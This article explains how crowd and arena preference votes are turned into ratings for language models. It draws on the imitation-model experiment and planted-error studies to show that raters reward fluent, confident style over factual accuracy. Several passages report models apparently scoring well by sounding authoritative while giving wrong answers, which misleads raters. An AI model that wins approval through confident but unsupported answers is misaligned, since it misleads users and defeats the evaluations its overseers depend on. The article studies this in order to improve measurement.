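# Evaluating instruction-tuned models with crowd workers: what preference ratings miss about factual errors and generalisation

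## How crowd preferences become a model's score

In crowd evaluation of language models, researchers show people two answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and combine many such votes into a score for each model. The people may be crowd workers, recruited through an online platform and paid for short judging tasks, or volunteers on a public website. Developers use the method mainly for instruction-tuned models. These start as base models, which have learned only to predict text, and are trained further on example answers or human ratings until they follow requests in ordinary language.

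OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked the outputs of models trained on those answers. The researchers used the rankings to build a predictor of human ratings, then tuned the model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When contractors compared the results, they preferred the tuned model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

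### Why a reference text is not enough

Before instruction-tuned models, researchers commonly scored machine-written text by its overlap with a human-written reference. BLEU, first used in translation, and ROUGE, first used in summarisation, both count shared words and phrases. This works tolerably when good answers resemble one another, but poorly for open-ended requests. Two excellent short stories about a bear at the beach, for example, may have hardly a phrase in common. Such requests are common. Ouyang and colleagues classed about 57% of the prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, the tasks that automatic scoring suits.

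Researchers had documented the weakness of automatic metrics well before chatbots. Novikova and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 automatic metrics and found that they only weakly reflected human judgement. On single outputs, the correlations of the word-based and grammar-based measures stayed below 0.3. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) identified part of the problem, which was that ROUGE gave low scores to bad answers but often to good ones too. The survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) notes that such metrics also do not catch a wrong name or number, so the move to human judges did not remove a working check on facts.

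Another survey, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), concluded that human evaluation remained essential. It also objected to correlating metrics with "quality", which it called vastly under-defined, and argued that no single number describes a system's performance. This objection also applies to a single score based on human votes.

### One comparison, step by step

A paid study starts with a fixed list of prompts. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) took 40 questions that need no special knowledge and prepared 12 versions of the answer to each. That gives 66 pairs of answers per question, or 5,280 comparisons across all 40 questions, counting both orders of each pair.

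The interface shows the two answers side by side and hides which model wrote which. Raters may favour the answer on one side whatever it contains. Wu and Aji showed every pair in both orders, which cancels this bias. Randomising the order is cheaper, and Ziegler and colleagues did this for the final evaluations in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

The instructions given to raters vary a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed guidance, trained their contractors and answered questions in a shared chat room. They asked the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but asked the same people to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. At the other extreme, Arena's *How It Works*, the guide to the largest public voting site, asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Votes cast under such different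 instructions are not obviously comparable.

The rater now chooses an answer or declares a tie. Some interfaces offer more options. NVIDIA's arena tool, according to its documentation, has a five-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, plus buttons for marking both outputs as bad and for skipping the match.

Wu and Aji used several quality checks. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and admitted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. No worker could give more than 20 judgements, and workers could not vote during the first 20 seconds. These rules select workers with good records and make them wait before voting, but they don't test whether workers know if an answer is true.

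Researchers need many votes because a single vote is weak evidence. They can ask several people about the same pair or spread the votes over many prompts. Wu and Aji's 377 workers gave about 14 judgements each, which comes to roughly one vote per comparison, so the repetition came from using 40 questions and two answer orders. Ouyang and colleagues collected more preferences per sitting by having contractors rank between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise preferences.

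### Paid crowds and arenas

An arena is a public website where volunteers write their own prompts and vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes the original design, in which a visitor types any prompt, two models answer, the conversation may continue for several turns, and the visitor picks a winner or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes the same basic sequence.

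Letting arena voters write their own prompts removes one weakness of paid rating, which is that crowd workers have to guess what somebody else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues warn that this guess can diverge from the user's intention. New prompts also keep arriving, so developers cannot prepare for a fixed list. But researchers give up control over almost everything else. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, and nobody had screened the voters. According to the *Chatbot Arena* paper, they are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models. Because voters bring their own prompts, there is usually no second vote on the same pair of answers to check the first against.

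Arenas therefore check votes after they are cast. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists filters to catch conversations in which a model reveals its identity, duplicate votes and, since September 2025, people whose voting pattern is statistically anomalous. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The company also corrects for biases that its own design introduces. In May 2026 it began counting votes from one-model chats that it had converted into battles partway through. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

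### From votes to ratings

The obvious score is a win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a plain average of wins ignores the strength of the opponents, so a model that meets weak rivals looks strong. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, deals with this by predicting each result from the two ratings. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

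$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a loss 0 and a tie one half. After the comparison A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, with $S_A$ the score A actually got and $K$ a constant that sets the size of the steps. With $K = 32$, the value Wu and Aji used, a win between equals moves each rating by 16 points. Because the ratings change after every game, the order of the games affects the result, and Wu and Aji repeated the calculation over 10,000 random orderings to wash this out.

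The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, uses the same curve without the sequence. Each model has a coefficient $\xi$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

A computer fits all the coefficients at once, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Setting $R = 1000 + 400\,\xi/\ln 10$ turns this formula into Elo's, and *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses this conversion to study Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with Bradley–Terry because Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates. It is also easy to extend with extra terms, which Arena uses to adjust its ratings for style.

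Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A model rated 400 points above another has 10-to-1 odds of winning against it, and adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction.

Suppose raters compare models A and B 1,000 times and choose A 450 times, B 300 times and a tie 250 times. Leaving out the ties, A wins 450 of 750 decisive votes, or 60%. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the rating gap is $400 \log_{10} 1.5$, or about 70.4 points. If B has the same lead over a third model, C, the gaps add up to about 141 points, and the formula predicts that A will beat C in 69% of decisive votes, even if raters have never compared the two.

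The 250 ties leave room for quite different summaries of the same votes:

| Way of counting the invented votes | Figure for A | Rating gap if read as a win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wins among decisive votes (450 of 750) | 60% | 70 points |
| Wins plus half the ties (575 of 1,000) | 57.5% | 53 points |
| Equal or better (700 of 1,000) | 70% | 147 points |

The last row, "Rated equal or better in 70% of cases", is the misleading one because it counts every tie in A's favour. Counted the same way, B is equal or better in 55% of cases. If the invented votes were instead 100 wins, 600 ties and 300 losses for A, A would still be equal or better in 70% of cases but would lose three quarters of the votes that weren't ties. This matters when reading published results, including those of a well-known 2023 experiment with imitation models, which are weaker models fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger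 one.

There is no settled convention for ties. Zilinskas and colleagues drop them, while Wu and Aji give each side half a point. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that scoring draws this way adjusts both ratings. With $K = 32$, a model rated 100 points above its opponent loses about 4 points by drawing, and the opponent gains them. Early leaderboard code, which a user quoted in the Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?*, also treated "both are bad" as a tie.

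A rating based only on which answer people preferred does not show whether either answer was acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, and 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". For the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, probably because voters had come to expect more. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This stability is a good argument for asking people to compare answers rather than grade them.

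Differences at the top of a leaderboard are often small. In the example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the first model leads the tenth by 63 points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of decisive votes between them. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

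### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement that would happen by chance. It is defined as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater voted at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, two raters who each choose the left answer half the time would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so if they agree on 70%, their kappa is 0.4.

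Raw percentages can overstate how well crowd workers and experts agree. The *Chatbot Arena* paper reports that voters and experts agreed on 73% to 83% of a sample of battles. In those battles, however, GPT-4-Turbo faced much weaker models, and voters chose it in 76% to 81% of cases and experts in 82% to 89%. If every rater always picked a winner, voters and experts choosing it at those rates would agree 67% to 75% of the time by chance. Wu and Aji, whose 12 sets of answers included many closer contests, measured a kappa of only 0.08 between crowd workers and experts.

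Even a high kappa would not show that the raters were right. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes, so two raters who both overlook an invented date still count as agreeing. The Arena experts were graduate students whom the researchers had told to check facts with a search engine, and they took three to five minutes over each comparison. The researchers attribute most of the gap between these experts and ordinary voters to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose ratings trained it, because success shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them. Ouyang and colleagues partly answered this worry by bringing in new contractors, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was evidently not peculiar to the first group. That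 result does not show whether the preferred answers were more truthful, which they tested separately.

### What the votes measure well, and who uses them

Anyone who reads the request and the answer can see whether the answer is relevant, keeps to a two-paragraph limit and is pleasant to read. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors recorded several such features separately, and found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 and missed the task altogether less often. Preference votes also directly record what users like. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that arena rankings measure this preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability.

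The method is widely used in 2026. Between early September and early October, Arena added new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral to its text leaderboard. Developers also enter unreleased models under codenames to see how the public responds, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Compar:IA's July 2026 data release contains about 208,000 reactions to at least 119 models. NVIDIA offers its arena tool for cases where "there is no ground truth to score against", and tells users to use something else when they have a correct answer and a metric that measures it.

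## High ratings without new abilities: the imitation-model experiment

In early 2023 several groups released small open models tuned on ChatGPT's answers. These imitation models seemed to come close to ChatGPT, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Imitation models are cheap to make, so many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon have no advantage left. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They built their own imitation models and evaluated them with crowd workers and with benchmarks that have known answers, and the two methods gave conflicting results.

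### How the researchers built the copies

The UC Berkeley team tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (word fragments) of imitation data. They wanted to see whether more imitation data would bring a model closer to its target.

Most of the experiments used a broad collection called ShareGPT-Mix. The largest part, about 50,000 conversations, came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The researchers added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The requests were varied, with an average BLEU overlap of only 8% between each request and the most similar other one, compared with 61% in an older instruction dataset of similar size. When the researchers sorted 50 ShareGPT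 requests by hand, 31% asked for open-ended writing, 16% were general questions and 16% concerned code.

The other dataset was narrow, so a model tuned on it imitates ChatGPT only at answering short factual questions. The researchers started with Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions on topics Wikipedia covers, such as who sang a certain song or when a film came out. They took ten of its questions with their answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for more of the same kind, which produced 6,000 questions and answers.

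### The crowd's verdict

For the human test, the researchers recruited 71 Mechanical Turk workers in English-speaking countries, each with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of 95% or more. The test used 255 prompts that were not in the tuning data. For each prompt, three workers compared an answer from ChatGPT with one from an imitation model, shown in random order and without the models' names. Each worker chose the answer with the better "overall subjective quality" or called them equal, and the majority decided the result.

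The workers judged the best imitation model, built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, equal to or better than ChatGPT on about 70% of the 255 prompts, and preferred ChatGPT on the rest. The sampling error is roughly six percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the result. But the 70% includes ties, so it does not show how often workers preferred the imitation model. The paper's phrase "competitive with ChatGPT" is therefore about as strong a claim as the result supports.

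The imitation models deserved part of this rating, because they stayed on task while the untuned base models often failed to follow the request at all. Ratings soon levelled off as the imitation dataset grew, but kept rising with the size of the base model. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge. It showed the same trends but preferred ChatGPT slightly more, so replacing the crowd with a model judge would not have exposed the problem.

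### The benchmark scores

On Natural Questions, broad imitation made the models worse:

| Tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad: ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow: synthetic questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, 11 points more than the original 13B model. After training on ChatGPT's conversations, the 13B model gave a quarter fewer correct answers. Training it on 6,000 short questions instead raised its score by 7 points.

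Scores on two other benchmarks, MMLU and HumanEval, also stayed flat or fell as the amount of broad imitation data grew. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks marked by running the code. Using a larger base model, however, raised scores on all three benchmarks. The peer-reviewed version by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, added GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and again reported little improvement from more imitation data.

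Gudibande and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a base model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, from roughly a thousand times more text than the imitation data contained. Fine-tuning then mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. They also repeat a warning from earlier writers that training a model to give answers its own knowledge cannot support may teach it to guess.

The Natural Questions scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly. A model that has learned to reply in full, friendly sentences can therefore lose marks for true answers, while practice on 6,000 short answers can raise a model's score without teaching it any new facts. The researchers suspect that scores fell because conversational tuning conflicts with the format of the benchmarks. The flat MMLU scores are better evidence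 that broad imitation added no knowledge, since the style of a model's answers matters less on multiple-choice questions.

### What the models did copy

The researchers also measured how closely the imitation models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. To set an upper bound, they compared two sets of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompts.

| Measure of resemblance | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
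|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, in GPT-4's judgement | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of tuning, the imitation model used lists almost exactly where ChatGPT would have. It picked up the confident tone much sooner, within the first 20 million tokens. Some of the imitation was useful, since the model's answers became less toxic as it learned to decline the requests that ChatGPT declines.

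One pair of answers in the paper shows why this resemblance is a problem for raters. The question was how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method in reinforcement learning. Both answers open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. The imitation model's list says that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic, and adding one is the improvement the question asks about. The researchers judged the imitation answer completely inaccurate. A rater who has never studied the subject could not tell from the text which answer is correct.

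### How familiar prompts hide poor generalisation

Holding prompts out of the tuning data ensures that the model has not already seen the question, but the question may still be of a familiar kind. Gudibande and colleagues removed any test prompt whose BLEU overlap with a tuning example exceeded 20%. But the typical request in the tuning data overlapped by only 8% with its nearest neighbour, so most new requests from the same websites would have passed the filter.

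The paper does not give the source of the 255 prompts. The original pool evidently included coding and non-English requests, since the researchers removed them, and both are common on ShareGPT. The crowd workers therefore probably saw the imitation models mostly perform the kinds of tasks they had been trained on.

An average over such prompts can conceal a complete failure elsewhere. If $w_i$ is the share of prompts of kind $i$ and $s_i$ is the model's score on that kind, the overall score is

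$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Suppose that 90% of prompts are of familiar kinds, on which raters judge a model equal or better 75% of the time, and the other 10% are of unfamiliar kinds, on which they do so 25% of the time. The overall score is $0.9 \times 75 + 0.1 \times 25 = 70\%$. In a test of 255 prompts, about 25 would be of unfamiliar kinds, and the weakness would show up only if somebody sorted the results by kind. A benchmark such as Natural Questions tests only one kind of task, so a model that is bad at that task cannot make up the loss on others.

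The researchers sensibly left out coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. But these made up 30% of the ShareGPT requests that the team had sorted by hand, and the ratings do not cover them. The coding results also show that familiarity with a type of request does not fully explain where the models improved. Requests for code were common in the tuning data, yet HumanEval scores did not improve. The models had evidently learned to answer such requests in ChatGPT's manner without getting better at writing programs that work.

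On the remaining prompts, the workers had little chance to check the content because they saw the request and the two answers without any sources or reference answer. The researchers set the pay per task, using the average completion time, to come to about $15 an hour. A worker who stopped to look something up would therefore have earned less per hour than one who judged by general impression.

### What the experiment measured and what it inferred

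Crowd workers gave a set of models ratings close to ChatGPT's, but the models did no better than their untuned versions on the benchmarks. The paper attributes this to confident, well-organised answers that deceived workers who lacked the expertise or time to notice the errors. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers did not measure what the workers knew, ask them to mark errors, or have experts judge the same pairs. They also did not vary the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

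Other explanations fit the same numbers. Many of the 255 prompts may have asked for stories, ideas or advice, where factual knowledge matters little and the imitation model may have been as good as ChatGPT. Some workers may have noticed mistakes and preferred the answer anyway. The benchmark questions also differed from the crowd's prompts, so a low score on Natural Questions does not show how many errors were in the answers the workers rated. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by planting known errors in otherwise identical answers.

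The researchers also note that ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions in training. This would exaggerate its lead over the imitation models, but it would not explain why those models failed to improve on their own base models.

### A second team's results

Within weeks a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published a wider comparison. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned LLaMA models on each of twelve instruction datasets, some written by people and some by other models. One was a version of the ShareGPT conversations, so their 13B results bear directly on the Berkeley experiment:

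| Test | Untuned LLaMA 13B | Tuned on ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five example questions in the prompt | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| MMLU, no examples | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), no source text | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Grade-school mathematics, step by step | 14.5 | 27.0 |

The first four rows largely support Gudibande and colleagues. Programming did not improve, and recall of facts without a source text got worse. On MMLU, tuning added seven points without examples, but little more than one when five examples had already shown the model what an answer should look like. This suggests that much of an apparent gain can come from learning the form of a test.

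The mathematics score, however, nearly doubled. This conflicts with the idea that imitation transfers only style, and with the Berkeley team's later report of little improvement on the same kind of problem. Wang and colleagues used a sample of 200 problems, but a gain of 12.5 points is too large to attribute to the sample. The two teams trained their models differently, and neither paper establishes why their results differ. Tuning on ShareGPT also raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, from about a quarter to 60%.

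Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap between preference and ability than the Berkeley team had. They had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The 13B model tuned on ShareGPT won 70.5% of these comparisons. The same base model tuned on Flan V2, a collection made from existing language-processing datasets, scored higher on MMLU but won 3.2%. Tuning on a dataset of worked solutions raised the mathematics score to 40.0, compared with 27.0 for ShareGPT, but the resulting model won 6.0%. Across the datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers.

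Their human test used 18 researchers and students, whom the team encouraged to use Google, so it did not repeat the crowd experiment. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the results. Its abstract says that human preferences failed to reflect the differences exposed by benchmarks, while the section on human evaluation says that the two largely agreed. That section compares only three pairs of models, too few to settle the question.

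The more useful result came from asking human raters separately whether each answer was acceptable in its own right. In GPT-4's comparisons, a 7B model tuned partly on the output of GPT models had a higher win rate than a 65B model tuned only on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%). But the human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often, a difference hidden by asking only which answer was better.

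In a direct reply to the Berkeley paper, Wang and colleagues agreed that existing datasets did not bring open models close to the best proprietary ones, and that the quality of the base model was extremely important. But they argued that imitation data could bring large gains if it covered a wide enough range of skills. For instance, a mixture of human-written and model-written data raised the 13B model's mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.5.

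### Distillation since 2025

The broader claim, that imitation is a false promise, has held up less well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's output, a process usually called distillation. The procedure was much the same as in 2023, except that DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could choose what the students would copy. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1 wrote solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek trained the students on only the correct ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the students built on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, were trained on about 800,000 samples.

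DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the students reason better than the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the two largest students, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, also outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in coding and mathematics. These tests have checkable answers, so the gains cannot come from pleasing raters.

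*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether distillation only makes existing abilities easier to reach, as the 2023 paper supposed fine-tuning to do. It used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If tuning only helped a model find solutions it could already produce, the untuned model should catch up when given enough attempts. Untuned models did catch up with those trained by reinforcement learning. But the pass@k curve for a 7B model distilled from R1 stayed clearly above that of its base model throughout, which the researchers take as evidence that the distilled model had learned new patterns of reasoning from R1.

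So imitation can transfer ability, even to a model smaller than the one whose Natural Questions score fell in 2023. The results differ mostly because of what the student model copies. ShareGPT conversations contain finished answers, right and wrong, on whatever subjects users raised. R1's students also copied the full working, from solutions that DeepSeek had checked, and were tested on the same kind of work. This is closer to the narrow imitation that also succeeded in 2023, but with more than a hundred times as many examples. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports some generalisation to new kinds of problem, but gains in mathematics and coding do not show that the students acquired R1's factual knowledge.

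The 2023 advice to start from a better base model also looks sound. The 7B student in the pass@k study began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics. The distinction between base model and imitation has also become less clear. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to pre-train R1's base model contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that broad imitation would need data on close to this scale.

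Gudibande and colleagues had softened their conclusion before R1 appeared. In the abstract of the 2023 paper, they flatly called imitation a false promise. In the 2024 version, they kept the phrase in the title but wrote in the abstract that imitation can be useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but falls short in other ways. Researchers now cite the study for a narrower point. *Imprinting* (October 2026), a paper on distillation, cites it to support the statement that imitating a teacher's outputs does not necessarily recover its capabilities.

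The finding about measurement has held up better than the finding about imitation, and DeepSeek's own development scores contain a close parallel. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model rather than crowd workers judges which answer is preferable, and 30.3 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. An intermediate version, built from the same base model with a few thousand conversational examples, scored 50.1 on AlpacaEval but only 17.8 on SimpleQA. The finished R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval and 30.1 on SimpleQA, practically the same SimpleQA score as R1-Zero. R1 deserved some of its higher preference score because it had become much better at following instructions. But anyone who looked only at the preference scores would have seen steady improvement across the three versions and missed that factual recall had dropped, then only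 returned to its starting level.

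## How little factual errors weigh in an overall rating

The imitation-model experiment left open how much crowd workers' votes depend on whether an answer is true. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* by planting known errors in the answers their raters compared. A revised version appeared at the COLING conference in January 2025.

### Planted errors

Wu and Aji began with the 80 questions Vicuna's developers had used to evaluate it. They dropped mathematics, coding and estimation because these need special skills, and creative writing and role-play because judgements of them are subjective. GPT-4 then wrote six kinds of answer to each of the 40 remaining questions: a correct one, three with factual errors, and two imitating English learners, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. It wrote each kind in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. GPT-4 sometimes left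 out the errors, so the researchers read every answer and edited where necessary.

The minor errors are mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and the major ones are false facts and bad advice. For a question about how to deal with stress, the answer with minor errors includes advice to sleep for 10 hours and meditate with a professional called John Zen. The answer with major errors includes advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and try "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

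The crowd workers judged all 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji also gave a sample of 200 to 20 people they call experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and had attended two tutorials on the criteria. The two groups' votes produced these Elo ratings:

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
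| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowd workers gave a 100-word answer with several major errors a higher Elo rating (1025) than a correct 50-word answer (970). That gap corresponds to an expected score of 58% for the wrong answer, counting ties as half. Experts ranked the two the other way round (892 against 1029), which puts the wrong answer's expected score at 31%.

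The same formula shows how often the correct 100-word answer should beat each of its flawed versions:

| Opponent of the correct 100-word answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, but half the length | 67% | 68% |

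Three major factual errors lowered an answer's crowd rating about as much as bad grammar did, and clearly less than halving its length did. Wu and Aji go slightly further in their abstract, claiming that answers with factual errors are rated above answers with grammatical ones. For major errors, that claim rests on a 10-point gap in the crowd's ratings, which is too small to mean much. The difference between major errors and short answers is much better supported.

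Careless voting does not explain this pattern. If some crowd workers had simply clicked at random, every gap in their ratings would have shrunk in roughly the same proportion. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, halving the length cost 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the experts, so the crowd's penalty was about 60% of the experts'. Averaged over the two lengths, major factual errors cost 50 points with the crowd and 234 with the experts, or about 21%. The crowd was therefore reading the answers closely enough to react to their length, and reacting far less to whether they were true. (Wu and Aji's own count has longer answers winning 57% of the time with the crowd and only 52% with the experts. This fits badly with the experts' ratings, but would make the contrast sharper still.)

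### How much the experts and the errors can prove

The expert results come from very few votes. Each kind of answer appeared in at least 28 comparisons, which Wu and Aji defend by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player. Any two particular kinds were compared directly only about three times, so most of the expected scores depend on comparisons with other kinds. A rough calculation puts the standard error of a gap between two expert ratings at around 80 points. The gap of 270 points between correct and badly wrong long answers is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap behind the 31% figure is 137 points, less than two standard errors, and the true percentage could lie anywhere from about 15% to just over half.

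The crowd's ratings are steadier, with about 880 comparisons for each kind of answer, but short answers with one minor error still scored 32 points above short correct ones. The crowd surely doesn't like small errors, so differences of this size are best ignored.

The experts were also not specialists in the subjects of the questions, so the effect of subject knowledge needs to be tested separately. They had more training in the task than the crowd workers and spent about two minutes on each comparison. Either could have made them more careful, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of education from the effect of taking time.

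The errors are artificial, which could bias the result in either direction. Real chatbots rarely make errors as glaring as recommending Floga. Such errors should be easier to spot than a plausible wrong date, in which case the experiment understates the problem. But an invented meditation teacher does little harm to advice about stress, so a rater who noticed the error could reasonably have given it little weight. GPT-4 also wrote each version separately instead of changing single facts in a fixed text, so the answers differ in wording and detail as well as in accuracy.

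### Errors that models make on their own

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied the mistakes that models make on their own instead of artificial errors. They collected 900 texts, some from four instruction-tuned models of the time and the rest from human-written references. The requests were to summarise news articles, describe products and answer "how to" questions.

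One group of crowd workers answered yes or no to whether each text had each of ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's limits, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. They earned 60 pence a pair and had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. A different group, paid 30 pence a pair, gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The separation matters because asking people to look for errors makes the errors count for more in their overall scores. When the researchers also asked the error-checkers for overall scores, those scores tracked almost every type of error more closely.

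The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowers the overall score. For text $i$, let $y_i$ be the overall score and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the text has error $j$ and 0 if it does not. The regression looks for weights $\beta_j$, each the expected drop in score when error $j$ is present. Hosking and colleagues used a variety called Lasso, which in its common form minimises

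$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{10}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{10}|\beta_j|$$

The first part measures how badly the weights predict the scores. The second penalises every weight, so an error type that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had by far the most influence on the overall rating, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less. When the researchers left out each error type in turn, the other weights hardly changed.

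The four error types that dropped out were also the rarest, and the Lasso penalty explains why. If an error occurs in a fraction $p$ of texts and is unrelated to the other errors, the common form of Lasso reduces its weight by $\alpha/[p(1-p)]$. For an error in 1% of texts, this reduction is about one point on the five-point scale, so the error gets a nonzero weight only if it lowers the rating by more than that. A weight of zero for harmful content therefore does not mean that raters accept it.

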